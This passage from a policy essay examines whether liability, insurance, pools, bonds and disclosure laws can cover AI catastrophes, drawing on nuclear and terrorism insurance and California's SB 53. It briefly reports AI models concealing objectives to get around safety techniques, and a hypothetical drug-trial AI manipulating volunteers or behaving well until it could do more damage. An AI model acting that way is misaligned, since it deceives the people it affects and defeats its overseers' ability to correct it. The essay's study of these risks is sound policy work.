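Auditors that kept working despite the risk of lawsuits might examine systems more thoroughly or might promise less. AVERI's example of a first-level conclusion is that an auditor with three weeks of access found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion would remain true even if the system helped with an attack the following month, so an auditor who feared lawsuits would write more like it. Auditors also cannot be held liable for much of what they had no duty to examine. After the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone, injured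 women sued TÜV Rheinland, the German firm that had approved PIP's quality system. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2017 that such a certifier had no general duty to test the implants or make surprise visits, though it had to act on evidence of a problem.

A narrower rule, making auditors liable for false statements about their own work, would probably work better. If an auditor says it ran 30,000 tests but ran only 300, a court can check its records. The auditor would not have to insure everyone against the model's mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, designed so that victims still have someone to sue. Ball proposes protecting certified developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Combining the two protections would increase the risk that victims of that misuse have nobody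 to sue, because a careless certificate could also block their claim against the developer.

### What the public learned from METR's access

An outside reader added information that was missing from the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In that version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic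 risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

People without access to Anthropic's records could therefore learn that its public wording was more reassuring than its private analysis. For that purpose, METR's report was a good substitute for public access, but METR needed to see the private version to write it. Anthropic could have shown METR only the public report, and METR would then have had nothing to compare it with.

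A customer with a narrow question, such as how often a model misses drug interactions, may need only a trustworthy auditor's answer. But a scientist who doubts METR's estimate, or another developer that wants to know whether its own research is speeding up in the same way, needs to see the evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. A regulator, though, could read the full report in confidence and send in a second auditor.

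## Which catastrophic losses are uninsurable?

A second audit might tell an insurer more about how likely a disaster is, but it would not make the disaster any cheaper. In 1982 Baruch Berliner proposed eight criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable, and scholars have since applied them to terrorism, pandemics and cyber attacks. Leung and colleagues condense them into six:

1. The loss happens by chance.
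2. The insurer can estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Losses are independent, so that one customer's bad year isn't every customer's bad year.
4. The largest possible loss has a limit.
5. A premium high enough for the insurer is low enough for the customer.
6. The policyholder doesn't cause the loss on purpose or become careless because of the cover.

The table applies these criteria to five ways AI could cause harm. Leung and colleagues scored two of them, the wrong answer and the failure of a widely used model. The scores for the other three are rough judgments based on the same criteria.

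| | Wrong chatbot answer | Failure of a widely used model | AI-assisted cyberattack by a state | AI-assisted pandemic | Loss of control of an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance event | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Assessable odds and size | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Independent losses | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Bounded loss | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Affordable premium | Yes | No | Only with exclusions | No | No |
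| No intent or carelessness | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

A wrong answer about two medicines is an ordinary insurable accident. Nobody plans it, and courts know how to estimate the cost of the injury. The score for independence is generous, though, because a model that gives one patient a dangerous answer may give it to everyone who asks the same question. Insurers limit this problem by counting related claims as one. Trout gives the example of a company with a $5 million limit per claim that suffers a data breach and faces 50 lawsuits. The insurer treats the breach as a single claim and pays at most $5 million for all 50.

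A state that uses AI to attack power stations chooses its targets and timing, so the loss is random only from the victims' point of view. Attackers also adapt to defences, which makes past attacks a poor guide to future ones. Insurers have mostly responded by excluding war and failures of critical infrastructure. But Leung and colleagues point out that insurers' decision to exclude a risk does not show that it is uninsurable. Insurers bore about $3 billion of the cost of the NotPetya cyberattack and stayed in business.

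Suppose a model helps someone make a virus that spreads around the world. No insurer has past claims from such an event. Restaurants in Lima and factories in Detroit would lose money in the same months, so an insurer could not use the premiums from one to pay the other's claims. The person who released the virus would have intended the harm, and the developer, though it did not intend the harm, would have chosen to release the model.

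Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and the developer cannot stop it. In its October share filing, Anthropic warns that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic also says that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. An insurer's inspector would have the same difficulty measuring alignment. Copies of one model would also probably share a fault, so they could fail in many places at once.

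Access to a developer's evidence would help with some of these criteria, by making the odds easier to estimate and letting an insurer notice if the developer became careless. The history of nuclear power suggests that insurers can manage without a long record of disasters. In the 1970s they estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of running a reactor, which Trout says was within the right order of magnitude. A government report from the time had put it at once in 20,000 years. But reactors change little over decades, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. The losses from a pandemic would also still be huge and arrive together, however much an insurer knew about the risk.

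### How one model's failure reaches thousands of customers

The thousand pharmacy firms in the earlier example each pay $2,500 a year to insure against a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $2 million claim. The insurer can expect about one claim a year. If claims are independent, the chance of more than five in a year is less than one in a thousand, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve.

Now suppose that all the firms use the same model, and that each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a faulty update injures a patient at every firm. The average cost is still $2 million a year, but it comes as a single $2 billion bill. The insurer must always have that money available. If investors want 5% a year for putting $2 billion at risk, the insurer must collect $100 million a year from the thousand firms, or $100,000 from each. Few pharmacies would pay 40 times as much for the same cover.

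The real premium would be lower if the same $2 billion also backed other risks, such as hurricanes, that are unlikely to cause losses in the same year. Insurers cover hurricanes this way even though each one causes thousands of claims. But a hurricane comes from outside, and meteorologists can measure its strength. Leung and colleagues argue that neither is true of a model failure. An update might make the model's answers worse, someone might find a security flaw in the provider's servers, or a regulator might order the provider to withdraw the model. Any of these could affect every customer at once, and there is no obvious scale for measuring its severity.

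An insurer can also limit how many houses it covers on one stretch of coast. To limit its exposure to a single AI model in the same way, it would need to know which models each customer relies on, including those built into software the customer bought. Customers and software vendors could supply this information without the developer revealing anything about its model.

Leung and colleagues consider the possible loss unbounded because the number of customers is large and growing. This slightly overstates an insurer's exposure, since policy limits cap the total it could owe. But the caps don't reduce the harm, and customers bear whatever the insurer doesn't pay.

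None of the products that Leung and colleagues studied covers the combined losses that one provider's failure would cause across many insurers' customers. They predict that insurers will start to cap their payments for any single provider's failure, or exclude such failures. The idea that these combined losses are the hardest AI risk to insure is untested, and they say it would be wrong if a serious failure caused losses at many companies without disrupting the insurance market much.

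A customer can reduce its own risk by arranging a second provider that could take over the work. It has little control over how carefully its main provider behaves, so Leung and colleagues see little danger that insurance would make customers careless here. That reasoning fails if the developer buys the policy, because the developer decides how thoroughly to test each update.

### How much could insurers pay?

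The largest property and liability policies, bought by companies such as airlines and nuclear plant operators, cover a few billion dollars each. Some companies hold several, so Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. AI developers have bought far less. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover, which is 1.5% of that amount.

The insurance industry as a whole has much more money, but it has promised the same money to many people. American property and casualty insurers have a surplus of about $1.1 trillion, which is the amount by which their assets exceed what they expect to owe. Trout estimates from their premiums that their policies have total limits of $30 trillion to $45 trillion. This works because only a few houses burn down each year. If every policy paid its limit at once, the surplus would cover less than 4% of the total.

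Past disasters show how quickly a loss could exceed these amounts.

| Event | Approximate cost | Compared with $20 billion | Compared with the $1.1 trillion surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya malware, 2017 | $10 billion worldwide | Half | 1% |
| Terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 | $32.5 billion in losses for insurers | 1.6 times | 3% |
| CrowdStrike software failure, 2024 | Tens of billions worldwide | Similar or several times larger | A few per cent |
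| COVID-19 | $16 trillion in the United States | 800 times | 15 times |

The CrowdStrike failure is the closest of these to the failure of a widely used AI model. A faulty update from one security company, not an attack, crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world.

The COVID-19 figure includes deaths and ill health as well as lost output, so victims could not have claimed all of it even if somebody had been liable. But a tenth of it would still exceed the entire surplus.

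Insurers may also stop selling cover long before they run out of money. After the September 11 attacks, they restricted terrorism insurance or stopped selling it, even though the loss was small relative to the industry's total resources. Construction projects stalled because banks often require such insurance before they lend. Trout expects something similar after an AI disaster, because many insurers are exposed through silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses.

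### Which developers could pay for a disaster?

In mid-2025 Trout asked which developers could survive paying $20 billion. Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thought most start-ups would plausibly go bankrupt. Anthropic, with annualized revenue of about $2 billion, was a possible exception, but only because investors might agree to rescue it.

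Anthropic could now absorb a loss of that size without outside help. Mowshowitz reads its share filing as showing $131 billion on hand. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, had larger cash reserves at the end of June 2026. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of Anthropic's money, and a $50 billion disaster, which would ruin a developer with $10 billion, would take less than 40%.

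OpenAI's position is harder to judge. It had no debt in June, so lenders would not compete with victims for its assets, but it was spending only $46 million a quarter on buildings and equipment (Dina 2026, *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look*), which suggests it owns little that a court could sell. It spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), so a $20 billion judgment would have roughly doubled the year's shortfall. But the company is valued at $852 billion (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*), and investors might put in more money to save it.

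Investors would not put more money into a developer than it would be worth after paying its victims. A developer could therefore pay at most its market value, and its cash is a rough guide to what it could pay without outside money.

| Developer | Resources | Loss it probably could not pay |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta | Net assets in the hundreds of billions and market values in the trillions (mid-2025) | Somewhere between several hundred billion dollars and the low trillions |
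| Anthropic | $131 billion on hand | More than about $130 billion, unless investors added money |
| OpenAI | Value of $852 billion, no debt (June 2026) | Unclear without its accounts, but well below $850 billion |
| xAI | Now part of SpaceX | Unclear, and dependent on whether SpaceX would have to pay |
| Mistral | Value of about $6 billion (mid-2025) | Probably well under $20 billion |

If xAI caused a catastrophe, victims could not count on Elon Musk's money, because shareholders generally don't have to pay a company's debts. Trout nevertheless thought that xAI was safer than other start-ups, partly because of Musk's fortune.

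All these thresholds are probably too high, because a disaster would also damage the developer's business. Customers might leave, and regulators might suspend the model that caused the harm. Anthropic has agreed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, about twelve times its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If its revenue collapsed, it would need its cash for those contracts. Suppose it went bankrupt owing $300 billion to victims and $200 billion to suppliers, with $131 billion to divide among them in proportion to their claims. The victims would receive about 26 cents on the dollar, or $79 billion in total.

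Liability can still work better for mid-sized disasters than it could in 2025. A developer that can pay $50 billion has a financial reason to prevent a $50 billion disaster, if the law would make it pay. Trout doubts that money is the main problem, however. Trout's gut feeling is that Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash, because the race for market share matters more to them. A company that fears losing everything to a rival next year may care little about a possible lawsuit.

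### Four kinds of loss

The size of a loss matters as much as its cause. A cyberattack might cost $1 billion or $1 trillion, and Google could pay for disasters that would bankrupt Anthropic. With those caveats, losses from AI fall into four groups.

| Group | Example | Rough size | Who could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurable now | A patient follows a chatbot's wrong advice | Up to $50 million for most customers, and perhaps $300 million for a developer | Insurers already selling AI cover |
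| Insurable with support | A faulty update disrupts thousands of businesses | Hundreds of millions to about $100 billion | Large developers and insurers, with help from a pool or a government |
| Too large for any private payer | A model helps someone cause a pandemic | Hundreds of billions to many trillions | Governments, and only in part |
| Beyond compensation | Humanity dies out or permanently loses control to AI | No meaningful figure | Nobody |

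Payment works best for losses that are already insurable. If a pharmacy chatbot's mistake injures a patient, he is compensated, and the insurer has a reason to insist that a pharmacist check the chatbot's answers. Transparency is still needed to help the patient prove his claim, let pharmacies compare models and show other pharmacies what went wrong. Regulators have less need to step in before each mistake, because the losses are small and the insurer can learn from them, although some patients will still be permanently injured.

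For losses that are insurable with support, all of those jobs remain, and whoever provides the support also needs to know how likely the losses are. A pool that covered the failure of a leading model would have to estimate how often its developer's updates go wrong and find out how many businesses depend on the model. The pool could get the developer's records in confidence, but customers would need a public warning, because they can only arrange a second provider if they know that the first is unreliable. After a state cyberattack of this size, private payers might have enough money but owe nothing, because the victims' insurers may exclude the loss and the developer may not be liable for what a foreign army did with its model. The attacking government will probably refuse to pay.

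The threat of damages also gives developers too little reason to take care when a loss is too large for any private payer to cover. Even Anthropic, with $131 billion, would bear less than 1% of the cost of a $16 trillion pandemic. So someone without the developer's financial interest has to judge before release which precautions are worthwhile, and needs the evaluation results to do so.

Victims would still need evidence to claim a share of any available money, and other developers would need to know which safeguard had failed. Letting buyers compare models would help much less, because most people killed in a pandemic would not have bought a model.

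Trout calls losses that threaten human existence obviously uninsurable, but argues that insurance might still reduce them indirectly. If smaller disasters share some causes with extinction, an insurer that works to prevent those disasters also makes extinction less likely. This is plausible for precautions such as better security around a model's weights. It is less plausible for a filter that blocks questions about viruses, which prevents some pandemics but does nothing about a model that deceives its developer.

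Even without the threat of damages, developers have a reason to avoid killing everyone, because they would die too. But according to Nolan, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic nevertheless continues to build more powerful models. A developer that expects its rivals to continue may decide that stopping would do little to reduce the danger to itself.

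Nobody would be left to bring a claim after such a loss, and there would be no later model to improve. Transparency could still make developers more careful in advance, help people learn from near misses and, most importantly, let someone intervene in time. Access at release might be too late for intervention. Anthropic's models already write much of its code and carry out a growing share of its safety research. Anthropic warns in its filing that misaligned behaviour inside the company could undermine that work or corrupt the training of later models. Outsiders would therefore need to examine a powerful model before its developer used it internally, when there might be no customer, insurer or victim to ask for the results.

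## Can pools, bonds or governments cover what insurers will not?

Insurers have refused to cover catastrophes before. In the 1950s power companies could not buy enough cover to risk building nuclear reactors, and after the September 2001 attacks insurers cut back terrorism cover. Congress stepped in both times, and several scholars want to adapt those schemes to frontier AI. Others would sell the risk to investors, or make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened.

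### The money behind American reactors

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes a reactor's owner liable for public harm from an accident and caps that liability at the amount of insurance the industry can provide. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes where the money for one accident would come from.

| Source | Most it would pay | When owners pay |
|---|---|---|
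| Private insurance for the site | $500 million | A premium every year |
| Owners of all 95 covered reactors | $15.0 billion ($158 million per reactor) | After the accident, up to $24.7 million per reactor a year |
| Surcharge of 5% on those owners | About $750 million | After the accident, if the rest is not enough |
| Congress | Whatever it votes for | Not applicable |

Without action by Congress, the total is about $16.3 billion. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure because it counts 94 reactors, leaving out a 95th that no longer operates but whose owner still takes part.

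Suppose an accident costs the public $4 billion. The site's insurers pay the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors split the other $3.5 billion equally, at about $37 million per reactor, even if they did nothing wrong. Because their payments are capped each year, this takes them two years. If the accident used up the whole fund, they would need more than six years. Congress would decide whether to pay for anything above the total liability limit, and the act doesn't say where that money would come from.

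After a severe release of radiation, the owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims can get paid more easily than under ordinary liability law. During the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, insurance staff advanced evacuated families money for living expenses, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The insurers paid about $71 million in total, the most for any accident under the act. Other owners have never had to contribute, so most of the scheme is untested.

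It would also be too small for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, whereas the American limit on liability for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. Critics call the limit a subsidy, since owners escape part of the cost of the accidents they might cause. But removing the limit doesn't ensure that owners can pay. Japan puts no limit on liability, yet its government had to intervene after Fukushima. Japan requires the owner of a large reactor to hold only ¥120 billion in insurance or other security, less than 2% of the damage from that disaster.

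### Inspectors and accident odds

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the private cover, employs nuclear engineers to inspect each site and can add a surcharge to the site's premium. Trout found that the engineers' ratings tend to agree with the federal regulator's reports and with the index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body.

The insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. For a country with 100 reactors, that means an accident every four years, compared with every 200 years under the government's estimate of one in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate more accurate.

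Some of this may have been caution rather than insight. Insurers charge extra for risks they are unsure about, so their premiums imply worse odds than they expect. They were also insuring machines that the government had licensed and engineers could inspect.

Federal oversight of nuclear plants remains extensive. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026) proposes more flexible rules that would still cover a plant from design approval to decommissioning. The industry's own inspectors also have power. When one company ignored their warnings, they went to its board and the federal regulator, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

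### A nuclear scheme for AI

Kierans and colleagues consider nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries they examined. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes copying the main features of its liability rules. The law would define "Critical AI Occurrences" as events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The definition might depend on the cost, the type of technical failure, or whether the event involved something like a biological weapon. The developer would be liable for these events up to a cap, without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance.

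Only the developer would be liable. If someone used the pharmacy chain's chatbot to plan a biological attack, the victims could sue the model's developer but not the chain. This would make insurance cheaper, because insurers would not have to set money aside for the same disaster under the developer's policy, the chain's policy and those of every company in between.

Trout would set the liability cap well above what the developer could pay, since bankruptcy already limits its losses. Trout suggests that a cap much higher than $200 billion would mainly make developers do less rather than take more care. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims rather than prevent disasters. Weil adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for a frontier model.

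The shared payments would also be harder to arrange. Five frontier developers would have to promise $3 billion each to match the $15 billion available from reactor owners. Google and Anthropic could afford that today, but after a disaster governments might suspend every similar model, and the developers would lose revenue just as the payments came due.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) also proposes a layered scheme in which the government would cover losses too large for the private sector. In return, it could demand better security, more transparency or a share of the premiums. The paper notes that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest net income, although no accident has yet been large enough to test that bargain. Tran asks what would justify using public money to cover a private risk when the technology does not clearly provide a public good.

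### Terrorism insurance after 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. After bearing $32.5 billion of the roughly $80 billion in damage, they excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. The price of each dollar of cover for O'Hare airport in Chicago rose more than 275-fold.

Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses, and after a large enough attack the government pays most of the insurers' losses above a deductible (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). For example, if an insurer had $1 billion in claims and a $200 million deductible, and the government's share of the rest were 80%, the government would pay $640 million and the insurer $360 million. The Treasury must later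 recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance premiums, unless total losses exceed a threshold set by law.

The same arrangement would create more moral hazard for AI. The owner of an office tower can do little to make a terrorist attack more or less likely, but a developer decides how thoroughly to test its model and when to release it.

Carpenter and colleagues want to copy a different part of the programme, a yearly exercise in which the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. All but the smallest insurers must take part. In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider, which needs up to a week to restore service. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and disability claims, and how much the government would have to pay. In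 one scenario involving nuclear plants, the losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

An AI version could simulate a week in which a leading model gave faulty answers to every business that uses it. Insurers would have to find out which of their customers depend on that model, which they need to know anyway. The exercise would estimate the cost of a disaster, but not its likelihood. The government could use the result to decide how much money to have ready, but not to judge whether a developer should delay a release.

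Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could spread around the world and be too large for an exercise designed for single attacks. They reply that terrorism also looked uninsurable in 2001. This is a good answer for a week-long failure of one model but a poor one for a pandemic, whose losses no insurer could afford to cover.

### Compulsory cover and a developers' mutual

In the 2025 article, Trout proposes requiring the few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of insurance against named catastrophes. The policies would have to cover biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure, which insurers would normally insist on excluding. Developers could not use captives to meet the requirement, because a captive would probably share its parent's overconfidence and do little to restrain it. The nuclear law, as reproduced by OpenJurist, is more lenient and lets owners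 count self-insurance towards their primary cover.

Hardly anyone would sell such policies today. From conversations with insurers, Trout estimates that a few hundred million dollars of cover would cost 6% to 10% of the limit each year, and that probably no one would sell much more than $500 million. Cover for an average nuclear site costs about 0.3%. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together. If they didn't, the government could force insurers to form a pool, which would charge more.

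A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so each member loses money when another has an accident. If Google and OpenAI shared a mutual, Google would have a financial reason to worry about OpenAI's safety, and both would gain from research that reduced claims. The developers could also lend engineers who understand frontier models to the mutual, as nuclear companies lend engineers to their own inspection body.

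The main difficulty is that these developers are fierce rivals. Anthropic is unlikely to welcome an inspector who will return to a job at OpenAI in six months. The mutual could hire permanent staff and keep their findings confidential, but it would then lose some of the peer pressure that makes mutuals effective. Trout also warns that under a negligence rule, a single insurer for the whole industry could reduce claims by keeping the industry's usual safety standards low, because courts tend to judge a company against common practice. Strict liability would remove that incentive.

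A $2 billion policy would add little to what Anthropic could already pay people it harmed. For the richest developers, the main benefit would be inspection by an insurer that would lose money if they caused harm. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, also favour compulsory insurance for some uses of AI. Three of the seven authors worked for the insurer Aioi Nissay Dowa or an affiliated laboratory, and insurers would gain customers from such a rule.

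### Selling the risk to investors

Insurers already pass some hurricane and earthquake risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors collect high interest on money that they lose if a specified disaster happens. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) propose that AI developers issue similar bonds. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets, so the developer could not spend it.

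The estimate assumes an expected loss of 2% a year on the money investors put up. Because the risk is new and poorly understood, investors would want several times that in return, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the $50 million total would support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million.

Suppose a developer with $1 billion in assets issues a $400 million bond and pays investors 12% a year, or $48 million. Investors lose their money if an attack using the developer's model cuts off power in two states for more than three days. No such attack happens for three years, so investors collect $144 million. Then attackers use the model to shut down part of the power grid, and a court orders the developer to pay $3 billion. The table shows the result if the power stays off for four days, and if it returns after two but the damage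 is just as great.

| | Off for four days (trigger met) | Off for two days (trigger not met) |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Lose $400 million, after earning $144 million | Lose nothing and keep the $144 million |
| Developer | Loses its $1 billion | Loses its $1 billion |
| Victims | Receive $1.4 billion and go without $1.6 billion | Receive $1 billion and go without $2 billion |

The bond helps the victims only if the trigger is met. The developer goes bankrupt either way, so the bond gives it no extra reason to prevent the attack. A richer developer that could pay the full $3 billion would save $400 million if the trigger were met, so it would have slightly less reason to be careful. Reti and Weil would counter this by charging each developer according to an independent index of its safety practices. Developers would have to publish measures of their risk and submit to outside audits, which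 Reti and Weil consider a benefit of the scheme.

The hardest part of designing a bond is choosing what triggers the payout. The bond could pay out once a court decides who caused the harm, but victims might then wait years for their money. A measurable event, such as a power cut, is quicker to confirm but can miss a real disaster. The bond could also pay out when AI losses across the industry pass a certain total. Nobody would have to trace the harm to one company, but careful developers would share the consequences of a rival's carelessness. Reti and Weil suggest that a measurable event could move the money into escrow until a court confirms liability.

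AI bonds may also appeal less to investors than hurricane bonds. A hurricane rarely affects the stock market much, but an AI disaster would probably lower AI companies' share prices, so investors could lose money on their bonds and shares at once. And $500 million is only 1% of a $50 billion disaster. Reti and Weil think the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. They add that a lack of buyers might mean the danger was greater than developers or regulators assumed. It might also mean that developers had told investors too little.

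### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which would make developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Their injuries are small compared with a catastrophe, but the deception shows that the system will act against its makers' wishes. The punitive award would reflect the risk that a more cunning system would have behaved well until it could do much more damage.

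The size of disaster that such awards can deter depends on how many near misses come first. If a developer could pay at most $20 billion for each near miss, a thousand near misses for every disaster would account for a loss of $20 trillion, but ten would account for only $200 billion. Weil accepts that if near misses are rare, governments may have to approve models before release, as they do with medicines.

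In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that the plan would work even if near misses were common. Such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, and judges and juries would reach very different estimates of the larger risk. A developer might decide that good lawyers were a less risky investment than safety research.

The plan would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses and withhold the kind of record that Hugging Face sought from OpenAI after the July break-in.

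### A government insurer that surveys experts

Trout instead proposes a government programme that every developer of a large enough model would have to join. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, based on the risk of disaster, and the government would cover losses too large for private insurers. Old nuclear indemnity fees depended only on a plant's power output, so owners could not reduce them by running a plant more safely. Trout wants the AI fee to fall when a developer reduces the risk.

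The government would estimate that danger by surveying outside experts, insurers, public agencies and the developers themselves, probably every year. It would pay respondents through the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method that rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 100 people say whether a certain kind of model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster within five years, and also predict how the others will answer. On average they predict that 15 will say yes, but 30 do. Those 30 earn a bonus because their answer was twice as common as predicted, and the other 70 get none because theirs was less common than predicted.

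This encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who privately believes the danger is high will expect that answer to be more common than most people predict. In theory, honest answers therefore earn the highest reward as long as most other people are honest too.

A developer would still be tempted to understate the danger to lower its fee. Trout would therefore exclude each developer's own answers when calculating its fee, and would heavily fine companies that colluded. The survey would appeal to developers because they could report how worried they were without disclosing the secrets behind their concern.

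But a survey can only collect what people already know. If the outside experts have not seen a developer's test results and the developer has not run the right tests, their combined answer will be largely a guess. Disasters are also too rare for anyone to check the estimates against what happens. As Trout notes, a government could not compensate anyone for human extinction either. For that risk, the fee would work only as a tax that discouraged dangerous training runs.

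The fees could help pay for safety research that no developer wants to fund alone. Trout suggests a matching formula that favours projects with several backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions, and the government pays the difference between that amount and the contributions themselves. A project with only one contributor would therefore get no government money. For the $100 million programme that would save each of three developers $60 million, each would contribute about $11 million and the government about $67 million.

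### What each scheme would need to know

Some of these schemes could pay victims with little information about the model itself. They would need much more to make developers careful.

| Scheme | To pay victims | To make developers careful |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-style pool | A definition of a critical AI event and an investigation of its cause | Regular inspections of every member |
| Terrorism-style backstop | Insurers' claims and proof that AI caused them | Safety conditions that someone can check |
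| Mutual with compulsory cover | An investigation of the cause | Inspection rights and a risk estimate for each member |
| Catastrophe bond | A trigger that outsiders can observe | Published risk measures and audits |
| Punitive damages for near misses | Records of the incident | An estimate of the disaster that nearly happened |
| Government insurer | An investigation of the cause | Risk estimates from people who know the test results |

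The European Commission can already evaluate models before release and demand information from developers. These schemes would probably need at least that much access to make developers much safer. A bond with a simple trigger could pay out without anyone inspecting the developer, but investors would be guessing at the price, and a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one. The yearly scenario exercise could also run with less access, but it wouldn't compensate anyone or reward safer models.

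A nuclear-style pool or a mutual would probably need more access than the Commission has used so far, because the pool's or mutual's inspectors would have to monitor each developer continuously rather than ask questions after an incident. Trout's survey comes closest to working without inspections, but a regulator would still be wise to check some developers' answers against their records, because the fees would depend on those answers.

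## Do lawmakers trade liability for disclosure?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws that require developers to publish their safety plans and report their accidents. Their lawmakers had to decide at the same time what to do about liability. A law can require disclosure without creating new liability, protect developers from lawsuits if they disclose, or impose both disclosure and liability.

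### California's two attempts

California first tried to impose both liability and disclosure. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut a model down. The attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

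A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the country's first frontier AI safety law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, said in an interview that the earlier bill was "more of a liability-focused bill" and SB 53 was "more focused on transparency" (quoted in Schwarcz and Wolff).

Since January 2026, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have had to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Smaller frontier developers don't need a framework, but every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

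Lawmakers weakened SB 53 before passing it. A California Legislature analysis shows they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also dropped the requirement that developers publicly disclose risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers instead give the state confidential summaries.

The $1 million cap applies to each violation of the law's own duties, such as failing to publish a document or breaking the developer's own framework, according to another California Legislature analysis. It is easy to misread as a limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people, which is how Schwarcz and Wolff describe it. The cap does not limit what victims can recover. If a model helped to kill 60 people, their families could still sue the developer for negligence and ask for far more. But the penalty is tiny as a deterrent, given that Anthropic took in $1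 million about every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026.

Leading developers have since published frameworks. Anthropic's, from December 2025, covers cyberattacks, several kinds of weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards that the company had not put in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It called its framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Outsiders could make the accusation because OpenAI had published its framework and the model's risk rating, but only the attorney general can seek a penalty.

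### New York, Illinois and the European Union

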